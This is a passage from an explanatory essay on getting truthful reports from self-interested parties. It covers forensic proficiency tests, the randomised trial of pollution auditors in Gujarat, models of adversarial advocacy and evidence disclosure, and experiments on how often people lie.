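The centre deliberately included difficult comparisons, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary casework. It treats "inconclusive" as an acceptable answer because worn or damaged items may not carry enough marks to support a conclusion. But an examiner who always answered "inconclusive" would never make an error by this measure. The centre partly guards against this by requiring examiners to give reasons for an inconclusive answer and having a second examiner review it. A contract based on planted cases would have to pay extra for correct definite answers, or a non-ethical examiner would avoid giving definite ones.

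Inconclusive answers were also 2.4 times as likely when the items came from different guns, so in cases like these, a juror who hears "inconclusive" should lower her estimate of the chance that the items came from the same gun, from 50 per cent, for example, to about 29 per cent. The absence of false matches is encouraging but rests on only 143 comparisons of items from different guns. Many of these came from the same cases, so they provide less evidence than 143 separate tests would.

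Houston's results measure analysts' accuracy but don't show whether incentives improved it. The gift cards reward analysts for recognising tests, not for analysing samples correctly, and there is no comparison group of analysts who did not expect planted cases. An older study suggests that secrecy matters. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories received some samples they knew were tests and others disguised as routine work. False positives and false negatives were more common in the disguised samples, so an announced test may make a laboratory look more reliable than it usually is.

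### Paying pollution auditors in Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives more direct evidence on incentives. Since 1996 the state has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. Plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480), but properly auditing a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

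Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw placed 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
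2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges visited without warning to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

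Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but in the repeat readings 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

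The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, but did not eliminate them. Under the new system, 39 per cent of auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings.

The plants responded by polluting less. When the researchers measured emissions again about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate is also partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings,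 the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report. Over 70 per cent of the pollution board's actions on readings more than ten times the limit were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's utilities. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, the figure was under 10 per cent. More accurate reports might have had little effect on emissions if the board had not been willing to act on them.

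### Why the auditors changed their reports

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did so in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared readings by the same firm, those at plants under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than those at plants under the old one. The results are therefore not explained by the new system attracting more honest auditors. The same firms reported more truthfully about some plants than about others, depending on how they were chosen, paid and checked, as one would expect of non-ethical agents.

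The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could accept a higher fee without reporting more honestly. Checks alone would still leave them wanting a reputation for leniency, because plants would choose whom to hire. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, with no similar jump under the old system. This is some evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own, but its timing was not random, so something else might have changed then.

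The bonus was probably too small to explain the auditors' honesty by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the readings properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than the usual practice, while the difference between the highest and lowest fees was 17,500 rupees. An auditor who cared only about her fee for that year would have been better off inventing the readings and accepting the lowest rate. Reports had also become more accurate in the first year, before there was any bonus. Auditors may have feared losing future work or their licence over bad results. Auditors in the control group also reported more accurately when the colleges had recently checked one of their plants, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

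These checks were possible because a factory keeps producing emissions after an auditor has measured them. Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman's contract and describe repeat measurements as a good substitute for planted violations in this setting. The pollution board can measure the same chimney again instead of arranging a violation. Emissions vary from day to day, so an honest reading may differ from one taken ten days later. The bonus formula reduced this problem by averaging the differences across nine pollutants. Repeat measurement would not be possible for a blood sample that the first test had destroyed.

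The checks also needed someone the researchers could trust. The engineering colleges did not audit plants of this category, so they had no need to please the plants as customers, and they reported to researchers who wanted to know the truth. They were the honest second examiner missing from the doping example. The trial shows that a trusted person who checks one reading in five can make indifferent auditors much more honest, but not that a system made up entirely of indifferent people could do the same. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors if the system ran for more than two years.

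The new system appears to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the audits, checks and pollution controls cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They call these figures tentative, partly because some of the costs of reducing pollution are not included.

### What Gujarat kept

The pollution board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but they needed permission from the state's High Court, which had created the audit system, and did not get it until 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random throughout the state, and the auditors receive a fixed fee. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by 3ie, which helped fund the trial, the board had still not introduced repeat measurements by 2019. Its officials read the audit reports themselves instead. None of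 the officials explained why, but 3ie suggests that the reason may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

This omission matters because random assignment and a fixed fee remove the auditor's reason to please the plant but, like the official on a flat salary, she still has no reason to measure anything. Officials who read her report cannot tell whether she took the readings, unless the numbers are obviously wrong. J-PAL describes the state-wide scheme as an expansion of the tested reforms, but neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives any figures for the accuracy of audits since 2015. The trial's 80 per cent reduction in false reports may therefore not apply to the system that Gujarat adopted.

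Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, held consultations on similar schemes, but as of 2019 neither state had changed its rules. Plants there still certified their own compliance in a yearly statement. 3ie points out that Gujarat had unusual advantages, because a court had already required outside audits and trained auditors were available.

Later trials by members of the same team have relied less on auditors. In Surat, factories installed devices that send continuous readings of their particulate emissions to the regulator. Half of 344 factories, selected at random, then joined a market for trading pollution permits, and their emissions fell by 20 to 30 per cent compared with the others. Factories in both groups had the devices, so the result measures the effect of the market, not of better reporting. Still, such a market needs emissions figures that the regulator and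 the traders accept. Continuous readings remove the need to trust an auditor's word, though somebody still has to prevent tampering with the devices.

Since 2017, a programme in the state of Maharashtra has published ratings of large plants, from one star to five, based on government tests of their particulate emissions. J-PAL reports early evidence that a public rating makes a plant more likely to receive a formal legal notice from the regulator. The ratings may put pressure on the regulator as well as the plants, since people can see when the regulator ignores a one-star plant. But the ratings depend on the honesty of the government's testers.

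In August 2025 India's environment ministry issued national rules for environmental audits. The rules provide for assigning auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*, and a new agency will certify auditors and monitor their performance. However, industries may also hire auditors to check their own compliance, as Mongabay India reported in *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). A plant that chooses its auditor this way can again look for a lenient one. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* also criticises the rules for gaps in transparency and in the division of authority, which could weaken the auditors' credibility. The accuracy of the new audits will probably depend on whether the agency pays for unannounced repeat measurements, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or only reviews the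 auditors' paperwork.

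## Can two sides that only want to win reveal the truth?

A criminal court cannot stage the crime it is judging or measure it a second time, so it listens to two opponents who each want to win. *An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (Landes, 1971) models such a contest. The prosecutor has a fixed budget and tries to maximise convictions, weighted by the length of the sentences. The weighting is needed because a prosecutor who only counted convictions would let a murder suspect plead guilty to a traffic offence. Her spending on a case raises the probability of a conviction, and the defendant, who wants to avoid prison, spends his own money to lower it. That probability also depends on evidence such as witnesses and alibis, and guilt affects the outcome only through such evidence.

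Landes noted that a prosecutor who only wants to win would suppress anything that made a conviction less likely, although he thought this might be unrealistic. The prosecutor in Rasmusen's *Convictions versus Conviction Rates* also values her conviction rate, which gives her a reason to drop weak cases. Neither prosecutor gains anything from being right. How much a judge can learn from them depends on whether they can fake evidence.

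### Evidence that nobody can fake

Evidence is *hard* if its holder can show it or withhold it but cannot forge it. In the earlier example, the jurors think a defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty and convict if that probability reaches 60 per cent, and a forensic test is right 80 per cent of the time. When the prosecutor could announce a result without showing it, she said "guilty" without running the test, and the jurors learned nothing.

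Now suppose the test produces a certificate that nobody can forge. The jurors convict only if they see a "guilty" certificate, which raises their estimate to 63 per cent. The prosecutor can get one only by running the test, and 38 per cent of tests produce one, so she will run it if it costs less than 38 per cent of what a conviction is worth to her. She still doesn't care whether the defendant is guilty, and there is only one sample and no second examiner. This cannot happen in Strulovici's model, because an investigator there can send a message unrelated to what she found.

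If the certificate reads "innocent", the prosecutor will throw it away. That does no harm here, because the jurors acquit unless they see a "guilty" certificate. In other cases, the outcome can depend heavily on what people conclude when they are shown no evidence.

### How secrecy unravels

Economists including Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued around 1980 that withholding hard evidence can be useless. Suppose a laboratory scores the evidence against a defendant from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong), and each score is equally likely. The judge knows the prosecutor has the score, and the prosecutor wants the judge to estimate it as high as possible.

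1. If the prosecutor always hid the score, the judge would assume the average, 3. A prosecutor with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show it.
2. A hidden score must then be 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so a prosecutor with a 3 shows it as well.
3. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a prosecutor with a 2 shows it.
4. Only a 1 stays hidden, and the judge can work out what it is.

Secrecy collapses here, from the strongest score down to the weakest, and the judge learns everything. This is also called unravelling, but it is the opposite of the incentive unravelling in the doping example, where honesty collapsed and the public learned nothing.

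The argument assumes that showing the score costs nothing and that the judge knows the prosecutor has it. Ronald Dye relaxed the second assumption in 1985. If there is only an even chance that the laboratory produced a score, a prosecutor with a 1 or a 2 can keep quiet and pass for someone who has nothing to show. The judge rates the evidence at about 2.6 when she hears nothing, so a prosecutor gains by hiding a 1 or a 2 but would still show a 3.

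The judge also has to be sceptical enough to assume the worst, and experiments suggest that many people are not.

### What people make of silence

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, ran a similar game with 173 people at the University of Nottingham. A sender drew a number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or stayed silent. A receiver then reported the number, or guessed it if the sender had not revealed it. Receivers earned more for accuracy, and senders earned more when the receiver's answer was higher. In a second version, two senders each drew a number, and the receiver chose which sender she preferred. The preferred sender had a 75 per cent chance of being the one who got paid.

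| | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who revealed a 1 | 7% | 9% |
| Senders who revealed a 2 | 25% | 41% |
| Senders who revealed a 3 | 71% | 85% |
| Senders who revealed a 4 | 91% | 98% |
| Senders who revealed a 5 | 97% | 98% |
| Average hidden number | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Average guess of a hidden number | 2.29 | 2.23 |

Unraveling began but stopped partway. Because receivers guessed about 2.3 when they saw nothing, a sender with a 2 generally gained by hiding it. But more than a quarter of lone senders with a 3 also hid it, which cost them money, so some senders misjudged the game too.

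Competition led senders to disclose more numbers, but it did not make receivers more sceptical. Receivers earned more only because they had to guess less often. However, the two senders were competing for the receiver's favour, as shops do, and not arguing over a single fact, as a prosecutor and a defence lawyer do.

Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, tried two ways of making receivers more sceptical. Some pairs of receivers could discuss the problem online for up to a minute before answering. Others played a version in which the sender was a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating. Neither change significantly affected the receivers' guesses.

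Players in Sheth's experiment received no feedback between rounds, but their guesses of hidden numbers still fell by about half a point over 30 rounds. Sheth also cites a 1989 auction experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which buyers learned to assume the worst. Experienced judges may therefore do better than these students, but a juror usually hears only one case.

### Adding an opponent

A trusting judge, who doesn't ask why someone might hide evidence, can still learn the truth if two parties have the same evidence and want opposite results. Suppose the prosecutor and the defence lawyer both have the laboratory's score, and the judge assumes it is 2.3 if nobody shows it to her. The prosecutor will show a 3, 4 or 5, because each is higher than the judge's guess, and the defence lawyer will show a 1 or 2, because each is lower. The judge therefore sees the score whatever it is.

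Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competition of this kind works. A sophisticated decision maker who knows which facts matter and what the parties want may not need competition, because her scepticism alone can lead the parties to disclose the evidence. If she is less sophisticated or less well informed, competition is not generally enough, but it can reduce or even remove her need for knowledge and scepticism when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, full disclosure requires at least one party to want the truth known, whatever it is.

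This condition fails when both sides dislike the same fact. Suppose two companies are competing to supply a drug, and the health service believes that one of the products works. If both companies have trials showing that neither product works, both will withhold them. A sceptical official might guess why both are silent, but a trusting one would buy a useless drug.

Opposed interests also don't help if only one side has the evidence. If the defence lawyer has never seen the laboratory's score, she cannot reveal that it is a 1, and the trusting judge goes on assuming 2.3. In the United States, prosecutors have had a constitutional duty since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) to give the defence important evidence in its favour. But a prosecutor who cares only about convictions will obey the rule only if she fears that someone will discover a breach. Whether she withheld evidence is also a hidden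 fact, and someone with interests of their own has to investigate it.

### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have their evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked in *Advocates* how to get people to look for it. They answered that two people who each argue one side may be easier to motivate than one person who has to investigate both, according to *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003).

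Suppose a judge imposes a standard sentence unless she learns of aggravating circumstances, which lengthen it, or mitigating circumstances, which shorten it. If she learns of both, they cancel out and she imposes the standard sentence. A search for either kind of evidence costs 1 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Everyone can see the sentence, but a contract cannot specify what counts as good evidence, so the court can base its investigators' pay only on the sentence.

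A single investigator is very hard to pay properly. If the court pays her for an unusual sentence, she will stop investigating after her first discovery, because evidence for the other side would bring back the standard sentence and cost her the reward. If the court pays her for a standard sentence, she can earn the money by doing nothing.

The court can solve the problem by using two advocates, paying one only for a longer sentence and the other only for a shorter one. Each wins if she finds evidence and her opponent does not, which happens 21 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.7). A reward of about 4.8 for winning therefore gives each advocate an average payment of 1, which just covers the cost of searching. With that reward, the two advocates together search fully for both kinds of evidence.

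Wanting to win does not disqualify an advocate. According to *Partisan Advocates*, which extends the model, hiring people who already favour one side even costs less than hiring impartial ones, and the saving is greatest when each of them argues for one side.

In the basic argument, each advocate has one chance to search. Beniers and colleagues let both advocates search for two periods. If the prosecution finds aggravating evidence early, the defence can no longer win a shorter sentence, only restore the standard one, so it stops searching unless the court also pays advocates for a standard sentence. But then an advocate may earn that payment without doing anything.

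Beniers and colleagues suggest letting the two sides search in turn, so that the court can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first one found. The court pays the second advocate about 3.3 for a standard sentence if the first found aggravating evidence, and the same amount for a shorter sentence if not. This keeps both advocates searching without overpaying either, though the process takes longer or leaves less time for each search. Reporting in turn is one of the conditions that make learning fail in Strulovici's theorems, but it does not prevent learning here because the advocates in this model cannot forge or conceal evidence.

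### When one side has more money

The two advocates in the sentencing example search equally well, but real opponents often do not. Suppose mitigating circumstances exist in half of all cases. A well-funded defence finds them in 60 per cent of the cases where they exist, which gives the 30 per cent success rate above, while a poorly funded defence finds them in only 20 per cent. When the defence finds nothing, the chance that they exist is still 29 per cent if it was well funded and 44 per cent if it was poorly funded. A judge who treats both failures alike will be too harsh on defendants with poorly funded lawyers. She could allow for the difference if she knew how thoroughly each side had searched, but neither side has any reason to tell her that it searched badly.

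In Landes's model, too, a defendant who can afford less help faces a higher risk of conviction on the same facts. Rasmusen's American data suggest that money also helps prosecutors. After adjusting for other differences between counties, prosecutors with larger budgets bring more cases and win a larger share of them. The data do not measure whether the additional convictions are correct.

Most cases never go to trial. Landes reports that in US federal district courts in 1967, only 13 per cent of defendants went to trial, while 73 per cent pleaded guilty. In his model, a plea bargain depends on what each side expects from a trial. Suppose both sides see a 30 per cent chance of a ten-year sentence, which makes the expected sentence three years. The prosecutor will accept a little less than three years to save the cost of a trial, and a defendant who dislikes risk will agree. An innocent defendant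 who faces the same odds would accept the same deal, so the public can learn very little from his plea about whether he did it.

### Misleading people with true data

Often only one agency or company sees the data, so it has no opponent. *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence* (Bird and Frug, 2025) studies how far such an agent can mislead people if it can choose which genuine results to report but cannot alter them.

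In the heat-treated alloy example, suppose each test is right two-thirds of the time, but a single laboratory now runs two tests every month and must publish exactly one of the results. The laboratory knows whether the treatment works and wants to keep the public from finding out. When the tests agree, it must publish the result they share, but when they disagree, it can publish either.

| | Treatment works | Treatment does not work |
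|---|---|---|
| Months with two "yes" results | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| Months with one of each | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Months with two "no" results | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| How often it publishes "yes" when the results differ | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| How often it publishes "yes" overall | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The public sees "yes" half the time in either case, so it learns nothing from the published results, even though every one is genuine and the laboratory can produce an unlimited number of them.

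This trick is impossible if the tests are right 80 per cent of the time. If the treatment works, both results are "yes" in 64 per cent of months, so the laboratory has to publish "yes" at least that often. If it does not work, the laboratory can publish "yes" in at most 36 per cent of months. The public can therefore learn whether the treatment works by counting the "yes" reports over many months. The trick stops being possible once the tests' accuracy exceeds about 71 per cent (1/√2).

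Bird and Frug generalize this in what they call the manipulation-proof law of large numbers. The ordinary law of large numbers implies that the frequencies in a long run of independent results approach the underlying probabilities. In the new version, each possible truth has a list of all the sets of long-run report frequencies that the agent could produce under that truth. If no set of frequencies appears on two of the lists, the public eventually learns the truth, whatever the agent knows, wants or does. If two lists share more than one set of frequencies, the agent can make people believe almost anything about those two possibilities. The only restriction is that the beliefs it produces must average out to what people believed at the start.

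That restriction still leaves a party plenty of room to influence the decision. In an example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor has to report the full outcome of her investigation, but she can choose what to investigate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to be guilty. The investigation that wins the most convictions points to all 300 guilty defendants and 300 of the innocent ones. The judge knows this and still convicts all 600, because each is exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent.

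Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can design any investigation and commit to it beforehand. Bird and Frug found that an agent who merely picks one of two genuine results each period can often do nearly as well. Suppose 30 per cent of companies have good products, each company knows whether its own product is good, and customers buy once they are 50 per cent confident that a product is good. If product tests are as accurate as the alloy tests, nearly 60 per cent of companies can persuade customers to buy in the long run. The method falls short only when customers' initial confidence is just below the level at which they buy, between 38 and 50 per cent in this example.

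The agent doesn't need to know the truth at first. In another of Bird and Frug's examples, a bureaucrat wants to stop a politician from carrying out either of two reforms, and neither person knows which reform is right. Each period he sees two results, each right 60 per cent of the time, and passes one on to her. For seven periods he picks at random, and he learns more than she does because he also sees the results he withholds. From then on he can choose results so that she learns nothing from them. Her confidence in either reform never rises above 94.5 per cent, so she will never act if she requires 95 per cent.

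How closely people read the reports can also matter. Bird and Frug describe an analyst who takes three readings, discards one as unrepresentative and reports the average of the other two. For some kinds of data, he can give his reports the same average and spread whichever of two possibilities is true, but particular values will still turn up more often in one case than in the other, so a careful reader could tell the two apart. With noisier data, he can make each value as common in one case as in the other, and then even a careful reader learns nothing from the reports.

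All of this depends on the laboratory being free to choose which result to publish. If a rule settled in advance which of the month's two tests it had to publish, the public would eventually learn the truth about the alloy. A rival who could see both results and publish the one the laboratory withheld would have the same effect.

### Forged evidence

A little forgery need not stop people from learning if there is enough data. In another version of Bird and Frug's model, the agent sees one result per period and can sometimes replace it with an invented one. If each result is right with probability φ and the agent can fabricate it with probability p, the public is certain to learn the truth in the long run as long as

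φ × (1 − p) > 1/2.

The public can therefore tolerate fabrication in up to 37.5 per cent of periods when tests are right 80 per cent of the time, and in up to 25 per cent when tests are right two-thirds of the time.

However, a trial may depend on a single recording. Suppose that a genuine video of the crime exists for half of guilty defendants and for no innocent ones, and that forgers produce a convincing fake in 1 per cent of the remaining cases. Jurors who initially put the chance of guilt at 30 per cent should be about 96 per cent sure after seeing a video. If forgers produce a fake in 10 per cent of the remaining cases, jurors should be only about 70 per cent sure. Genuine videos also become less convincing, because jurors cannot tell them from fakes.

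Strulovici names deepfakes and synthetic DNA as limits on hard evidence. He cites a 2010 study by Frumkin and colleagues, who showed that people can make blood or saliva with any DNA profile they choose. Chemical marks on natural DNA, known as methylation patterns, can help to expose such samples, but the comparison is difficult. He also points out that technology lets people tamper with evidence more anonymously than before. Jurors then need an expert to tell them whether the evidence is real, so they must again rely on somebody's word.

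As of 2026, US federal courts have no special test for deepfakes. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, such as testimony from a person who was there. The other side can dispute it, and the jury decides. In 2025 the committee that drafts the rules considered letting a party who produced evidence of fabrication force the other side to show that the recording was more likely genuine than not, but it held the proposal in reserve. A witness who cares only about the verdict can therefore still get a fake in front of a jury by vouching for it, and has little reason not to unless she expects somebody to expose her.

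## How much honesty, or belief in honesty, is enough?

Suppose Laboratory B is honest with probability p, meaning that it will test the last blood sample and report the result whatever the cost. Otherwise, it skips the test to save money and repeats whatever Laboratory A announced. Laboratory A does not care about the truth and does not know whether B is honest.

Let each test be right 80 per cent of the time, and let the athlete be equally likely to be doped or clean. If A tests its sample and reports the result, an honest B will contradict it 32 per cent of the time, because one of the two tests will be wrong. If A guesses, an honest B will contradict it half the time. Testing therefore lowers A's risk of contradiction by 18 percentage points if B is certain to be honest, and by p times as much if it may not be. If A pays a fine F whenever B contradicts it, A will test as long as

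0.18 × p × F ≥ c.

The fine has to be at least 5.6c if B is certain to be honest, and 111c if the chance is only 5 per cent. Strulovici notes in a footnote that even a small chance p of honesty can keep earlier reporters honest if their rewards and punishments are of the order of 1/p. At 5 per cent, that makes them 20 times as large as when honesty is certain. A loses about 1.8c on average in either case, because it pays the larger fine less often.

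A limit on fines therefore also limits how rare honesty can be. If A cannot lose more than 100c, the chance that B is honest must be at least 5.6 per cent. Bias increases the fine needed. With a 5 per cent chance that B is honest, the fine rises from 111c to 667c if A gains publicity worth 10c from announcing a positive result.

When the fine is large enough, nearly everything the public learns comes from A, the laboratory that does not care. A positive result from A raises the probability of doping from 50 to 80 per cent. If B agrees, the probability rises only to 80.5 per cent, because B is probably repeating A's result.

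Small chances of honesty also add up. If 20 more laboratories follow A and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being honest, the chance that at least one is honest is 64 per cent. An honest laboratory can discipline everyone who reports before it, as long as it has a sample to test. Hurwicz's rare "intervenors" would discipline a corrupt hierarchy in the same way, and the engineering colleges did so with the auditors in Gujarat.

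### Being honest and being believed

Laboratory A tests because it believes that B may be honest, and it may be wrong about that.

| | Others trust B | Others do not trust B |
|---|---|---|
| B is honest | A tests, and the public learns from both | A does not test, and the public ignores B's result |
| B does not care | A tests, but the public also believes B's invention | Nobody tests |

Strulovici gives two reasons why an honest laboratory is of little use if nobody trusts it. The public disregards its findings, and so learns nothing from the tests the laboratory pays for. And because the findings seem worthless, nobody can use them to reward or punish anyone else.

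Mistaken trust does make A truthful, but it also misleads the public. Suppose everyone is sure that B is honest, when in fact B always reports a positive. If A also reports a positive, the public becomes 94 per cent sure that the athlete doped, when it should be 80 per cent sure because only A's test supports this. If A reports a negative, the public stays at 50 per cent when it should fall to 20. A also pays a fine every time it truthfully reports a negative. It would probably notice this after a few cases and then stop testing.

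If the evidence lasts, the expectation of honesty can be self-fulfilling. A laboratory that expects its successors to be honest has a reason to be truthful, so its predecessors are right to expect truthful reports from it. Strulovici observes that it may then be hard to tell people with a conscience from people who merely behave as if they had one. This dependence on trust also means that a scandal at one laboratory may remove other laboratories' reason to test, even if their own staff have done nothing wrong.

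### How many people lie when nobody can catch them?

Economists and psychologists have measured honesty mostly with dice and coins. A participant rolls a die in private, says what she rolled, and earns more for a higher number. The researcher can't tell whether she lied, but can compare the group's reports with what fair dice would produce.

In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. If the most a participant could earn were $1, consistent liars would average $1, honest people about 50 cents, and the actual participants about 62 cents. Participants therefore gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes from a few cents to $50 made hardly any difference, and participants who reported many times claimed somewhat less.

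*The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, covered two further tasks. In one, a participant advises another player and can gain by misleading him. In the other, she reports how many number puzzles she has solved. The paper estimated that about half of the participants lied in each of these tasks and in the die-roll studies, compared with 30 per cent in the coin-flip studies. These rates are compatible with the modest gains that Abeler and colleagues found, because many liars claim less than they could, as when someone rolls a 1 and reports a 4.

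These averages are less reliable than one would expect from the number of participants. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias in almost all their measures, and 77 per cent of the experiments used students. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) point out in *Meaningless Means #3* that the averages also depend on which experiments researchers happened to run. One team tempted people in 16 countries to lie for a chocolate, under three conditions, and Gerlach and colleagues counted this as 48 coin-flip experiments. Counting it once would raise the share of liars in coin-flip studies from 30 to 35 per cent. The die-roll studies include 12 Franciscan nuns who apparently told no profitable lies. Gerlach and colleagues replied that the shares were 50 per cent for dice and 30 per cent for coins after they corrected some errors and tightened their criteria. Journals have also retracted several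 papers on dishonesty after allegations of data fraud.

Still, only an enormous error would bring the share of honest people in such experiments down to 5 per cent. If half of all laboratories were honest, a fine of about 11c would be enough to make Laboratory A test its sample.

### Honest reports from people paid to mislead

In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2018) studied reporters who, like many professional forecasters, earn more if others think them well informed. The reporter drew a ball and saw the colour of its shell, which might not match the colour of its core. She then reported the shell's colour. An evaluator saw the report and the core, and judged how likely the reporter was to have had good information. The reporter earned up to €1 a round, depending on that judgement.

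When eight out of ten cores were blue, a reporter who saw an orange shell did better to say it was blue, since blue would probably match the core. Reporters still chose to report truthfully in 34 to 37 per cent of rounds, even after gaining experience. In the version with human evaluators, about 30 per cent of reporters told the truth most of the time, whether or not it paid.

Some of this honesty may have been error. In one version, computerised evaluators treated every report as true. A reporter who saw an orange shell gained only about 10 cents on average by lying, and 34 per cent of choices were truthful. When six out of ten cores were blue, lying cost her about 22 cents on average, yet 35 per cent of choices were untruthful. Lying against one's own interest was therefore about as common as telling the truth against it. The group that was truthful throughout is better evidence of a real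 preference for honesty.

### What cheap lies and free facts leave untested

A prosecutor's promotion is worth far more than $50. Abeler and colleagues doubt that higher stakes would make everyone lie, because a 500-fold increase had so little effect. But the evidence on money is mixed. In the advice task, Gerlach and colleagues found more lying when the rewards were larger. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of 10,923 participants who could cheat together, also found more cheating when the financial incentives were high. This is worrying if two laboratories can contact each other and coordinate their reports.

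The people who take a job may also differ from the average participant. In one experiment that Joe and colleagues describe, German students chose between two dice games. They could win €2 in the first, but had to roll in front of the experimenter. They could win only €1 in the second, but rolled in private, so it made sense only for someone who meant to cheat. The second game was chosen by 47 per cent of the students, and practically all of these seem to have been ready to lie. If weakly supervised jobs attract people in the same way, the share of honest people in them may be well below the share among students.

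The bigger gap is that the participants got their information without effort or expense. A participant who has rolled a 2 knows it and only has to decide whether to say so. Laboratory B has to pay for a test before it has a result to report. Someone who hates lying might skip the test and say that the sample was unusable, or persuade herself that the first laboratory's result was good enough. None of these experiments measured how many people would go to effort or expense to find out the truth when nobody would ever know whether they had, which is the kind of honesty that p stands for.

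Why people are honest also matters. Abeler and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why people lie so little. Participants drew from an urn and received money if they reported a winning draw. When the share of winning draws rose from 10 to 60 per cent, which made a reported win more believable, the share of people who lied to get the money rose by almost 30 percentage points. People also lied less when the experimenters could see the true draw. The explanation that fits best is that people want both to be honest and to seem honest.

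Only the first of these wishes would help with the last blood sample. A laboratory that merely wants to seem honest cares about what people believe, and their beliefs depend on the reports. So it is still non-ethical by Strulovici's definition, and it will announce whichever result looks more credible.

### How far a tiny preference for honesty can go

Economists who design rules for collecting information have found that even very weak honesty can have large effects. Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Epistemological Mechanism Design*, consider people who all know the truth. They each announce a probability at the same time, and a planner fines each of them according to the squared distance between their announcements.

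Suppose two laboratories both know the athlete doped. A selfish laboratory does best to announce the number it expects from the other on average. An honest laboratory also wants to avoid the fine, but it slightly dislikes lying, so it announces a number closer to the truth, say by 2 percentage points. Each laboratory thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other is honest.

1. Suppose they start out expecting each other to say 50 per cent. An honest laboratory would then say 52.
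2. The average announcement to expect is therefore 50.1, so a selfish laboratory says 50.1.
3. An honest laboratory would now say 52.1, which raises the average to 50.2, and so on.

No number below 100 per cent is stable, so truthful reporting is the only equilibrium.

The theorem requires even less than a 5 per cent chance. Truth is the only equilibrium if and only if it is not *common knowledge* that everyone involved is selfish. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If their selfishness is common knowledge, the laboratories can settle on any number, and the planner may learn nothing. Otherwise they tell the truth, even if both are selfish and each knows that the other is. For example, it is enough that A thinks B may be unsure whether A is selfish.

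This removes the main weakness of paying for agreement, which is that people can also agree on a lie. But it requires people to reason through many steps. In the example, getting from 50 to 98 per cent takes 480 steps of 0.1 points each. Two laboratories that had settled on a convenient lie might never start this reasoning.

This model also does not help with the last blood sample, because its laboratories learn the truth for free. If B would give up only half a cent to avoid lying, it will not pay one cent for a test. Under a common definition of weak honesty, a *partially honest* person tells the truth unless a lie would make her better off. *Single-peaked domains with designer uncertainty* (2021) shows that one such person can allow a planner to carry out a very large class of decision rules. Kartik and Tercieux's *Implementation with Evidence* likewise finds that small preferences for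 honesty greatly widen what a planner can achieve. But a partially honest B would still not run the test, because it would be better off without it.

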